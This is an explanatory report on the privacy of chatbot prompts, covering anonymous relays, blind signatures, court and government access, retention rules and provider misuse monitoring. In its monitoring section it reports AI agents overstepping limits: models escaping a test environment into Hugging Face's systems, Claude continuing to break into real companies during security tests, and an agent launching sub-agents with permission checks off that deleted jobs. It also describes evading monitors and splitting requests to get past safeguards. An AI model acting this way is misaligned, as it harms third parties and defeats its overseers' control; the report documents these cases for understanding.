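An anonymous relay hides the sender's internet address but, unlike redaction, leaves the text unchanged. Apple, Meta and OpenPCC place such relays in front of their enclaves. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that the relay can't read it. If the hosted model doesn't run in an enclave, the relay provides only anonymity, and the provider can still read and store the whole prompt.

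An ordinary reseller, which forwards prompts to the provider under its own account, offers weaker privacy. It also hides the customer's address from the provider, but it can read the prompts, so the reseller rather than the provider knows both who is asking and what they ask.

The provider also has to be paid, but a normal login would identify the user, whom the relay is meant to keep anonymous. Apple avoids this with single-use credentials that it signs without seeing, a method called a blind signature. In a toy version, the provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number smaller than 33 by raising it to the power 7, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives back the original number.

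The laptop picks 5 as its credential and 2 as a random disguise. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7, with the lawyer's payment. The provider signs the 7 and returns 28. The laptop divides 28 by its disguise, 2, to get 14. Later it sends 5 and 14 through the relay with a prompt. The provider computes 14³, which is 2,744, divides by 33, and accepts the request because the remainder matches the credential, 5. At the time of payment the provider saw only 7 and 28, so it can't connect the prompt to the lawyer's account. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

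The relay and the provider could still identify the lawyer by comparing when messages pass through. A relay with few users also protects anonymity less. If only three law firms use it, a question about settlement law has three likely sources. Chat programs normally resend the earlier messages with each new one, so the provider can tell that all the questions in a conversation came from the same person.

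The text of a question is often enough to identify the person who asked it. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers to use, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters from the *New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, mainly from searches about her town and about people who shared her surname. People tell chatbots much more than they tell search engines. They paste in CVs, emails with signatures and letters on headed paper, and a relay delivers all of it unchanged. Starting a new conversation for each unrelated question limits how much the provider can piece together, but it does not help when a single message contains the user's name.

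## Court orders and government access

Hiding the settlement letter from a provider's staff does not necessarily hide it from a court or the police. A state can compel a company to act against its policies, and can sometimes forbid it to tell anyone. A state can reach a prompt in five main ways. It can demand records the provider already holds, order the provider to keep records it would have deleted, order it to change its software, collect traffic from the network, or seize machines and put pressure on chip makers. Private parties can also ask a court to order a provider to keep or hand over records, as the *New York Times* did in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

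The table shows what a state could obtain in each case.

| What the state does | Ordinary hosting | Zero data retention | Enclave | Homomorphic encryption | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands stored records | prompts, answers, account data | account data | account data | account data, perhaps ciphertext | whatever the user has saved |
| Orders the provider to keep records | all future prompts | future prompts, if the order overrides the promise | ciphertext | ciphertext | nothing, as there is no provider |
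| Orders a software change | future prompts | future prompts | future prompts, probably with a trace in a public log | future prompts, through a changed app | future prompts, if the user installs the change |
| Collects traffic | timing and size now, perhaps text later | the same | the same | the same | nothing, if the machine stays offline |
| Seizes machines or presses a chip maker | logs and prompts in memory | prompts in memory | prompts, after a hardware attack or a forged attestation | ciphertext | saved chats on an unlocked machine |

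### Demands for stored records

Anthropic's report on government requests separates content, meaning prompts and responses, from other data such as a user's name and email address. In the US, a search warrant can compel a company to hand over content, while a subpoena, which is easier to obtain, can compel it to hand over the other data. Since January 2026, OpenAI's policy has been to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

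The latest published numbers are small but rising. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page, and the rest come from the two companies' half-yearly reports.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
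| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases, covering 84 accounts. Content requests have risen elevenfold in eighteen months, but 146 in half a year is still very few for a service with more than a billion weekly users. In August 2025, Altman told reporters that "one really big case" would be enough to convince people that chatbots need a different approach, according to Axios. He wants conversations about health or law to have the same legal protection as those with a doctor or lawyer.

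These counts are incomplete. Anthropic publishes its US national security demands a year late and only as a range, which for 2024 was 0 to 99. The table also omits the seven preservation requests Anthropic received in late 2025. In such a request, an agency asks a company to keep an account's data while the agency obtains the warrant or subpoena it needs to see it. Under US law, the company must keep the data for 90 days. Demands from private litigants fall under a separate policy, OpenAI (2026), in which OpenAI promises to notify users before any disclosure where that is legally possible and appropriate. The other side in the lawyer's dispute could therefore try to get the letter from OpenAI without involving the police, although OpenAI says it will produce only what the law permits.

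Zero data retention, enclaves and homomorphic encryption all leave the provider with only account data to hand over, though OpenAI receives over four times as many requests for account data as for content. With a local model, the state has to approach the lawyer, who would normally learn of the demand and could contest it. For hosted services, Anthropic also asks government agencies to go directly to the customer where possible.

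### The New York Times case

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, and they suspected that users who had copied articles might be especially likely to delete their chats. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the chats it would normally have deleted.

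According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. The court clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no copies of their prompts to preserve. The order did not test whether a court could make a provider start recording these customers' prompts.

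OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving the output of certain agreed accounts. In October, OpenAI said it was holding data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It gave no date for deleting the data.

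The publishers also wanted to read conversations. By OpenAI's account, they first demanded 1.4 billion. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that they asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI drew this sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. In October 2025 it proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

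The judges thought chats containing no news articles were still relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's existing limits on who could see the evidence protected those interests adequately. Stein also distinguished chatbot users from people whose phones have been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Someone using an enclave could reply that they never gave the company anything it could read, but the court was not asked to consider that argument.

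OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. Removing names gives only partial protection, as the AOL searches showed. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from another 88 million logs and produce them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. If OpenAI produces them all, the total will reach 108 million.

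In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting too much data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of destroying chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles. The copyright claims were still undecided in early November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

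OpenAI's deletion promise had an exception for legal requirements, so the company did not break it. Few users, though, would have expected a newspaper's copyright claim to trigger that exception. A lawyer who deleted the settlement letter from a personal account in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by July, but a copy would have gone into the separate store and may still be there. Chats deleted in 2023 had probably disappeared long before the order, so the 20 million were probably mostly conversations that users had kept.

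### Whether a private AI cloud is beyond a subpoena

Supporters of private AI clouds, which run models inside enclaves, sometimes argue that a subpoena can't reach users' queries. That is largely true of the text of past prompts. If the service stores nothing and the enclave works as designed, the provider has no readable conversations to produce, and an order like Wang's would at most preserve ciphertext.

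Even with private inference, a subpoena could obtain the provider's metadata about a lawyer's account. It could also obtain copies of the text that may exist elsewhere, such as on the lawyer's laptop, in the law firm's records or with another company whose app sent the prompt to the enclave. A service that remembers past chats has to store them somewhere, and if the only keys are on the user's phone, investigators will seek access to the phone.

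A subpoena also asks only for what exists, whereas some governments can order a company to build something new.

### Orders to change the software

The British government has ordered Apple to maintain the ability to help with investigations, though the case concerned backups rather than AI. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for most iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even when it receives a warrant. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025.

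According to press reports, the government later withdrew one notice and issued another that applied only to British users. Constantin (2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*) reported in August that Apple was challenging the narrower notice. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Officials had refused for almost two years to confirm or deny that the notice existed.

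The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and is due to hear the question in the first half of 2027. The notice's contents remain secret. Apple questions whether the government can use the act to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than necessary, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain help it has given the police for years. As of 21 November, new British users could not turn the feature on, and Apple had told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off.

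The Apple dispute is the closest precedent for private AI because encrypted backups and private inference are both designed to prevent a company from reading its customers' data. If the tribunal upholds the notice, a government might try the same approach on an enclave service. The provider could add a backdoor or withdraw the service from that country, as Apple did with its encrypted backups. Withdrawal would be more honest, but users who then moved to an ordinary chatbot would be sending their prompts to a company that can read them and must comply with warrants, giving the government much of the access it wanted without a backdoor.

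### Whether a transparency log would expose a forced change

Suppose a government secretly orders a provider to change its enclave software to send copies of certain prompts to the police. The lawyer's laptop would not connect until the provider had added the changed version to the public log. Ordinary hosting has no such obstacle to a secret order.

But the entry alone would not show what had changed or why. Providers update their software regularly, and a forced change could be a few lines in a routine update. Outsiders would still have to find it, after a wait of up to 90 days in Apple's case, and the provider may not be allowed to confirm it. The Record noted that the law would have barred Apple from saying that a British notice was the reason it withdrew its backup feature.

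A government could also order a change to the app on the laptop, which server logs do not cover. With homomorphic encryption, the app is the obvious target. Local programs that update themselves are exposed in the same way, but a firm can keep using a version it has already examined.

A transparency log protects better against secret orders than against public ones. If a legislature publicly required every AI service to keep prompts readable, the log would record the software that complied, but it would not keep the prompts private.

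### Traffic on the network

A state can tap a cable without the provider's help. Encryption hides the words of a conversation, but the Whisper Leak tests showed that the timing and size of encrypted responses can reveal its topic. Whisper Leak tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Only some providers have announced protections, so users of other services may not have them.

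Zero retention and enclaves don't stop an observer from seeing the timing and size of encrypted messages, because both concern what happens after the data arrives. An enclave that streams its answer token by token produces the same kind of traffic pattern as an ordinary server, unless its designers add padding. A relay hides the user's address from the provider, but someone watching the user's own connection can still see when messages pass and how large they are. Homomorphic ciphertexts come in fixed sizes that depend little on the words inside. A local model sends nothing over the network unless the software around it does.

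### Recording now and decrypting later

A state that cannot read encrypted traffic today may store it and decrypt it later, a strategy security agencies call "harvest now, decrypt later". The usual worry is that a future quantum computer will make this possible. In *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*, Woollacott (2026) described the strategy in September as one of the agencies' leading concerns.

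On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the finding was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

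Officials have not said which kind of algorithm is affected, so it is unclear whether recorded prompts could be decrypted. Modern TLS uses one algorithm to agree on a key and another to sign messages that prove the server's identity. Someone who breaks the key agreement can decrypt old recordings. Breaking only the signatures would let them impersonate a server from then on, but not decrypt conversations that have already finished.

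According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, the NCSC wants organisations with high-value data to aim to complete their most urgent steps in moving to post-quantum cryptography by 1 January 2031. Changing the algorithms protects only what people send afterwards. Zero retention and deletion don't protect earlier traffic that someone has recorded, because that person still has a copy.

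The danger depends on how long the text stays sensitive. The lowest amount the lawyer's client would accept is much less sensitive once both sides have signed, so decrypting a recording of it in 2035 would do little harm. A journalist who names a confidential source, or a patient who describes an inherited disease, needs the text to stay secret for much longer. For them, a local model on a disconnected machine is the only approach covered here that leaves no traffic to record.

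### Seized machines and chip makers

With ordinary hosting, a government seldom needs to seize a server, because it can order the provider to hand over stored data. If the provider doesn't retain prompts, there is less to hand over, but the prompts still pass through the server's memory while it runs.

A state that seized an enclave server and switched it off would probably learn little. To read prompts, it would have to carry out one of the hardware attacks described earlier, on a running machine that users still trust. It would therefore do better to leave the server in place and get the data-centre owner to cooperate.

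A government could order a chip maker to sign a false attestation, which would leave nothing unusual in the software log. No such order is publicly known, but one might well be secret. Apple's two-vendor rule makes this harder because a state would need help from both vendors. But Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Google and Apple are all American companies, so two independent vendors can still be subject to the same government.

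With homomorphic encryption, a state would have to solve the lattice problem the encryption relies on or get the key from the lawyer's laptop. With a local model, it would also target the laptop, where strong disk encryption protects saved chats only while the machine is locked or off.

### Laws that require providers to report

Other laws require providers to pass on some of what they see. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that forwards reports to the police, but does not require them to search for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, over 800 times the number of government requests it received for content. The two figures measure different things, but they show that far more information reaches the authorities through the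 company's reports than through demands for particular users' chats.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the same period. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Both methods need a readable file. Filing a report can also override a deletion promise, because US law requires the provider to preserve what it reported for a year.

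The European Union's Digital Services Act more broadly requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. How far this applies to chatbots is less clear, but Anthropic already publishes reports under the act for some features of Claude.

These duties depend on what the provider knows. A company that can't read prompts has nothing to report, and in the United States it would not be breaking the reporting law. If OpenAI moved ChatGPT into enclaves without any detection inside them, most of its reports would probably stop, and legislators would face more pressure to require some form of access.

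## What providers learn by monitoring usage

Providers also want prompts to stay readable for reasons other than reporting crimes. Safety monitoring means examining usage, by software or by people, to find misuse and catch AI agents that misbehave. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of this work requires only brief access to a single prompt, while some requires weeks of records from many customers. The table lists seven monitoring functions, roughly in order of how much the provider has to see.

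| What monitoring does | What the provider has to see |
|---|---|
| Block a request | one prompt, and perhaps the answer |
| Link requests | many prompts, and which accounts sent them |
| Confirm or clear a flag | the flagged text and what surrounds it, read by a person |
| Suspend an account and warn victims | enough to identify the user and the people targeted |
| Notice stolen credentials | a customer's normal traffic, for comparison |
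| Notice an agent overstepping | its instructions and all its actions |
| Study how people use models | a large store of past traffic |

### One blocked request and the people behind it

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes to the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus that could help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this case and others from December 2025 to August 2026. The classifier needed only the text of the request, which the service could have discarded a second later. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company runs such classifiers on all traffic, including traffic it doesn't store.

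Anthropic's staff looked further into the blocked prompt because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The platform hid its customers' prompts by sending them through a service with zero data retention, and its developers later diverted biology prompts to more permissive models. The blocked prompt contained none of this information, and Anthropic probably learned much of it from accounts the developers used outside the zero-retention service.

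Stored transcripts can also help clear users of suspicion. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking harmful biological content were off on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges there, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could search them for misuse afterwards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own report, the search flagged 62 transcripts that were not authorised tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

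### Patterns across requests and accounts

In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese studio using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. The apps advertised only human users, but over two weeks more than 4,700 invented characters chatted with at least 25,000 people on them. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. The fraud combined these chats with false advertising and fees for further messages, and no single exchange contained all three.

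Other operators split their work deliberately. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was writing guidance software for rockets and had spread the work over many sessions to hide what it was for. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spying software, but it refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into small, harmless-looking web-development jobs.

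OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters a simpler example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, though either question alone could come from a student.

### Bans and warnings

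Once a provider has linked the activity to particular accounts, it can ban them and alert others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run fake romances, investments and gambling sites, and to impersonate the police. A request to translate an affectionate message would not have revealed any of this, and OpenAI began its own investigation only after a lead from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. Some chats also mentioned workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape, suggesting that some of the scammers were trafficking victims, though OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances.

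Anthropic contacted the victims of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, but by then the affiliates had taken more than a terabyte from one technology company. Bans also don't always keep people out. The operator of the virology platform returned within days of the ban in May, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

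### Stolen keys and overstepping agents

An API key is a secret code that identifies a paying customer's software to the service. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole one from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. In both cases the keys were valid, and the provider attributed the requests to the wrong people.

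A stolen account or key is easiest to spot by a change in the customer's behaviour. According to rud.is, Anthropic had seen attacks through compromised accounts and keys, and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. If someone stole the law firm's key, the firm would want the provider to notice that a customer who normally drafts letters had begun probing other companies' networks. With zero retention, the provider would have no earlier text to compare with the new requests.

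Misbehaving agents can be just as hard to spot from a single step. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests and found three incidents in which Claude, told to break into a fictional company, had broken into a real one (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

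A reviewer who saw only one command from these tests would have seen a model following the exercise's instructions. The full record showed that the targets were real and that the oldest of the three models had continued after recognising this. The earliest incidents dated from April and the review began on 23 July, so a 30-day deletion policy would have erased the records of those incidents by then. But these were Anthropic's own tests, so keeping the records did not reduce any customer's privacy.

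In another case, rud.is reports, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record that could confirm this.

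### Studying misuse in bulk

Providers also study past misuse to improve their defences. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and then updated its classifiers. The most common use was making attack tools, for which 67.3% of the accounts were used, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company learned about the security habits of a covert influence operation from work reports that the operation's members had asked ChatGPT to polish.

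Anthropic has also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company argues that AI providers now see threats that governments can't. The search also let a private company see unpublished research that mostly posed no unusual danger.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule that it keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models, which it calls Mythos-class, took effect on 9 June 2026. It first applied to Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. The first is that attackers sometimes send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, a technique called best-of-N jailbreaking.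 The second is that state espionage and data extortion may be visible only when software compares many requests.

Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule applied to businesses with zero retention, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

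Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) raised a concern about government visibility because the 30 days matched a period in a White House order on AI. But by Forrester's description, that order concerns companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government, not customers' prompts.

Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses had more practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Many of these businesses also work under rules about who may see certain information, including privileged legal material, which would include the lawyer's settlement letter.

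In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but that it was "essential" for detecting attacks spread over several requests. Anthropic later offered eligible customers an exemption that covers only their internal applications and is meant to last until a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud is ready.

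### How much misuse shows only across many requests

Anthropic argues that providers of the strongest models must keep data, because some serious misuse is visible only across many requests and finding it requires stored data.

The dating apps and the rocket software are good evidence that such misuse exists. It is less clear how common it is, because some long operations also included a single request that revealed their purpose. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier lists and price enquiries that Anthropic calls individually mundane, but also had it write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A good classifier might have caught those briefings without any stored history.

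Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what share of serious misuse it catches from single requests, what share it catches by linking several requests, or how much it misses.

Linking requests can also cast suspicion on innocent people. The two questions in Houze's example could come from a security tester hired by the company. Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10 million accounts belonged to serious attackers, and a system caught 95 of them while wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 other users, it would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

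The best public figures on errors come from Anthropic, which banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Users appealed 398,000 bans and won 42,000 appeals, or about 11%. The error rate across all bans could be much lower than 11%, since people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Wrongful bans could also outnumber successful appeals if many wrongly banned people gave up. Most bans probably have nothing to do with espionage or weapons, so the figures are of little use for estimating errors in those cases.

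Anthropic replies that keeping data reduces false alarms, which Forrester lists among the rule's stated purposes. This is plausible, because a longer record would show that the security tester was testing their own client. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions and sometimes to harmless questions. A provider that keeps these requests can also examine them and correct its classifiers. But a person may have to read the text, so reducing false alarms may expose some innocent users' prompts to a reviewer.

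### Whether detection needs stored text

Providers can link some accounts to each other or to known groups without reading prompts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with known hacking groups. At least one account was registered with an email address reportedly also used to send fraudulent messages. Anthropic uses metadata to spot networks of fake accounts. A provider could also save a short label for each request and discard the text.

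Providers learn of some misuse through outside tips. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had used a stolen API key to access models they were not supposed to use.

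A provider that receives a tip still needs records to examine. Labels may not be enough, because they record only what the system's designers thought to look for. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic could check its old tests for something new only because it had kept them in full. This is a strong argument for keeping text, though it supports keeping it for much longer than 30 days.

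Anthropic's published cases are weaker evidence for the particular rule it adopted. Only one case of misuse in its September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos. Most of the detections seem to have relied on traffic that Anthropic already kept, so they support ordinary retention more than its extension to businesses with zero-retention contracts. The best evidence for the extension is the virology platform, whose users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention after the bans. Stolen business keys are another reason for it, because a thief using a zero-retention customer's key also gets zero retention.

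### Who bears the cost of a store

Storing users' text puts innocent people at risk, even if detection requires it. Several Chinese AI companies secretly sent their customers' conversations to Claude and used the answers to train their own models. These conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who probably did not know that Anthropic would receive them. In one case they included working passwords for a Russian government database. The companies that forwarded the data were at fault, and Anthropic's investigation exposed a practice that their customers could not have discovered. But the text a provider stores still contains secrets about people who never agreed to its terms, such as the client in the lawyer's letter.

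Stored text can also be stolen or demanded by a court. Anthropic limits how much is exposed by deleting text after 30 days, and it offers eligible customers control of their own encryption keys. But a court can suspend deletion, as one did in the *New York Times* case. A law firm that uses Fable under the 30-day rule lacks the protection that OpenAI's zero-retention customers had in that case, and Anthropic's exception for legal duties would allow a similar order to extend the 30 days.

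Misusers can also leave a monitored service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform, covering about 25 million SIM cards, for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't affect the platform, which runs on local models in the customer's own facilities. Other misusers use several services at once, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each provider therefore sees only part of such an operation, and nothing that happens on a downloaded model.

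Providers can reply that pushing people to weaker models is worthwhile in itself. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and switched to models with weaker safeguards. Both cases are evidence for blocking requests, which doesn't require storing them. The benefit may also be brief, since by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one.

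The argument also doesn't show that the provider must hold the stored data. Someone has to keep the records, but the customer could do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted this in August and September 2026, when they announced systems that can leave the data with the customer.

### How much harm monitoring prevents

No published study measures how much harm monitoring prevents. The companies report bans and describe cases, but a ban does not necessarily prevent a crime. At least 14 of the 42 organisations that the French-speaking hacktivist targeted had suffered a break-in before the campaign ended. In a different case, Anthropic shut down a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles but attracted little interest. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to find an audience, so this one might have failed without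 the ban.

OpenAI says the Cambodian scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of people, but it does not know the total losses and could not verify the individual losses mentioned in the chats. Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective" in a report that described cases of criminals evading them.

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that benefit from looking vigilant, and Anthropic's also supports a rule that its customers disliked. Their admissions of failure are more credible than their claims of success, because companies gain little from admitting failure. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude had complied over many sessions and no safeguard had stopped it. Some reported successes also have outside support, such as Microsoft's separate account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributed to a Russian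 espionage group.

Outsiders have tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use, though not its monitoring of customers. According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to evade this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic raised its own risk estimate because of cyber incidents that all occurred in one type of traffic, of which the monitor checked only 0.2%. If the monitor picks requests at random at that rate, it has about a 45% chance of checking at least one request from a 300-request incident.

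In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions about the 141,006 test runs that it said Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and dates the runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

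## Safety monitoring when provider staff cannot read content

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to look for misuse without their staff reading customers' text, but the promise doesn't cover software. A program has to read the lawyer's prompts to find a pattern in them, and in both companies' designs the provider supplies that program. Neither company explained the difference between staff and software reading the text when it first described its plans in August 2026, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

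Keeping employees out protects the lawyer from a curious engineer. It does much less to stop an intruder who takes over the scanning program, or a government that orders the provider to change it, because the program can already read the text. Homomorphic encryption keeps the provider's programs as well as its staff from reading the text, but then no program can report misuse to the provider.

### What zero data retention removes

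Zero data retention limits what the provider stores, but the provider's software still reads each request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems evaluate every interaction separately and send OpenAI a signal naming the type of activity when they find a risk. A classifier therefore reads the whole settlement letter once, and OpenAI then discards the letter.

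With zero retention switched on, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of its misuse logs and ignores any instruction from the customer's software to save a response. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps text out of the misuse logs but lets customers keep using features that save data. Customers need OpenAI's approval for either option, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

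OpenAI's developer documentation lists several exceptions to zero retention. The company scans every uploaded image and file for child sexual abuse material, and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. Zero retention also doesn't cover many features, including saved conversations, batch jobs, stored files and fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. If a law firm uploads contracts to OpenAI's file store, they stay there until someone deletes them, even if the firm's prompts have zero retention.

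Some features create smaller gaps. A background task keeps its answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the model sends.

OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after notifying that customer in writing.

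### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing lets OpenAI run automated checks across related requests, which requires a record of those requests. OpenAI previewed the system on 19 August 2026 and planned to begin the rollout in September. Besides ordinary zero retention, its documentation now describes three arrangements, which differ mainly in who holds the record.

| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the record contains | Who at OpenAI may read it |
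|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | nowhere after the request | nothing | nobody |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | storage the customer controls | prompts and responses | nobody, unless the customer shares it |
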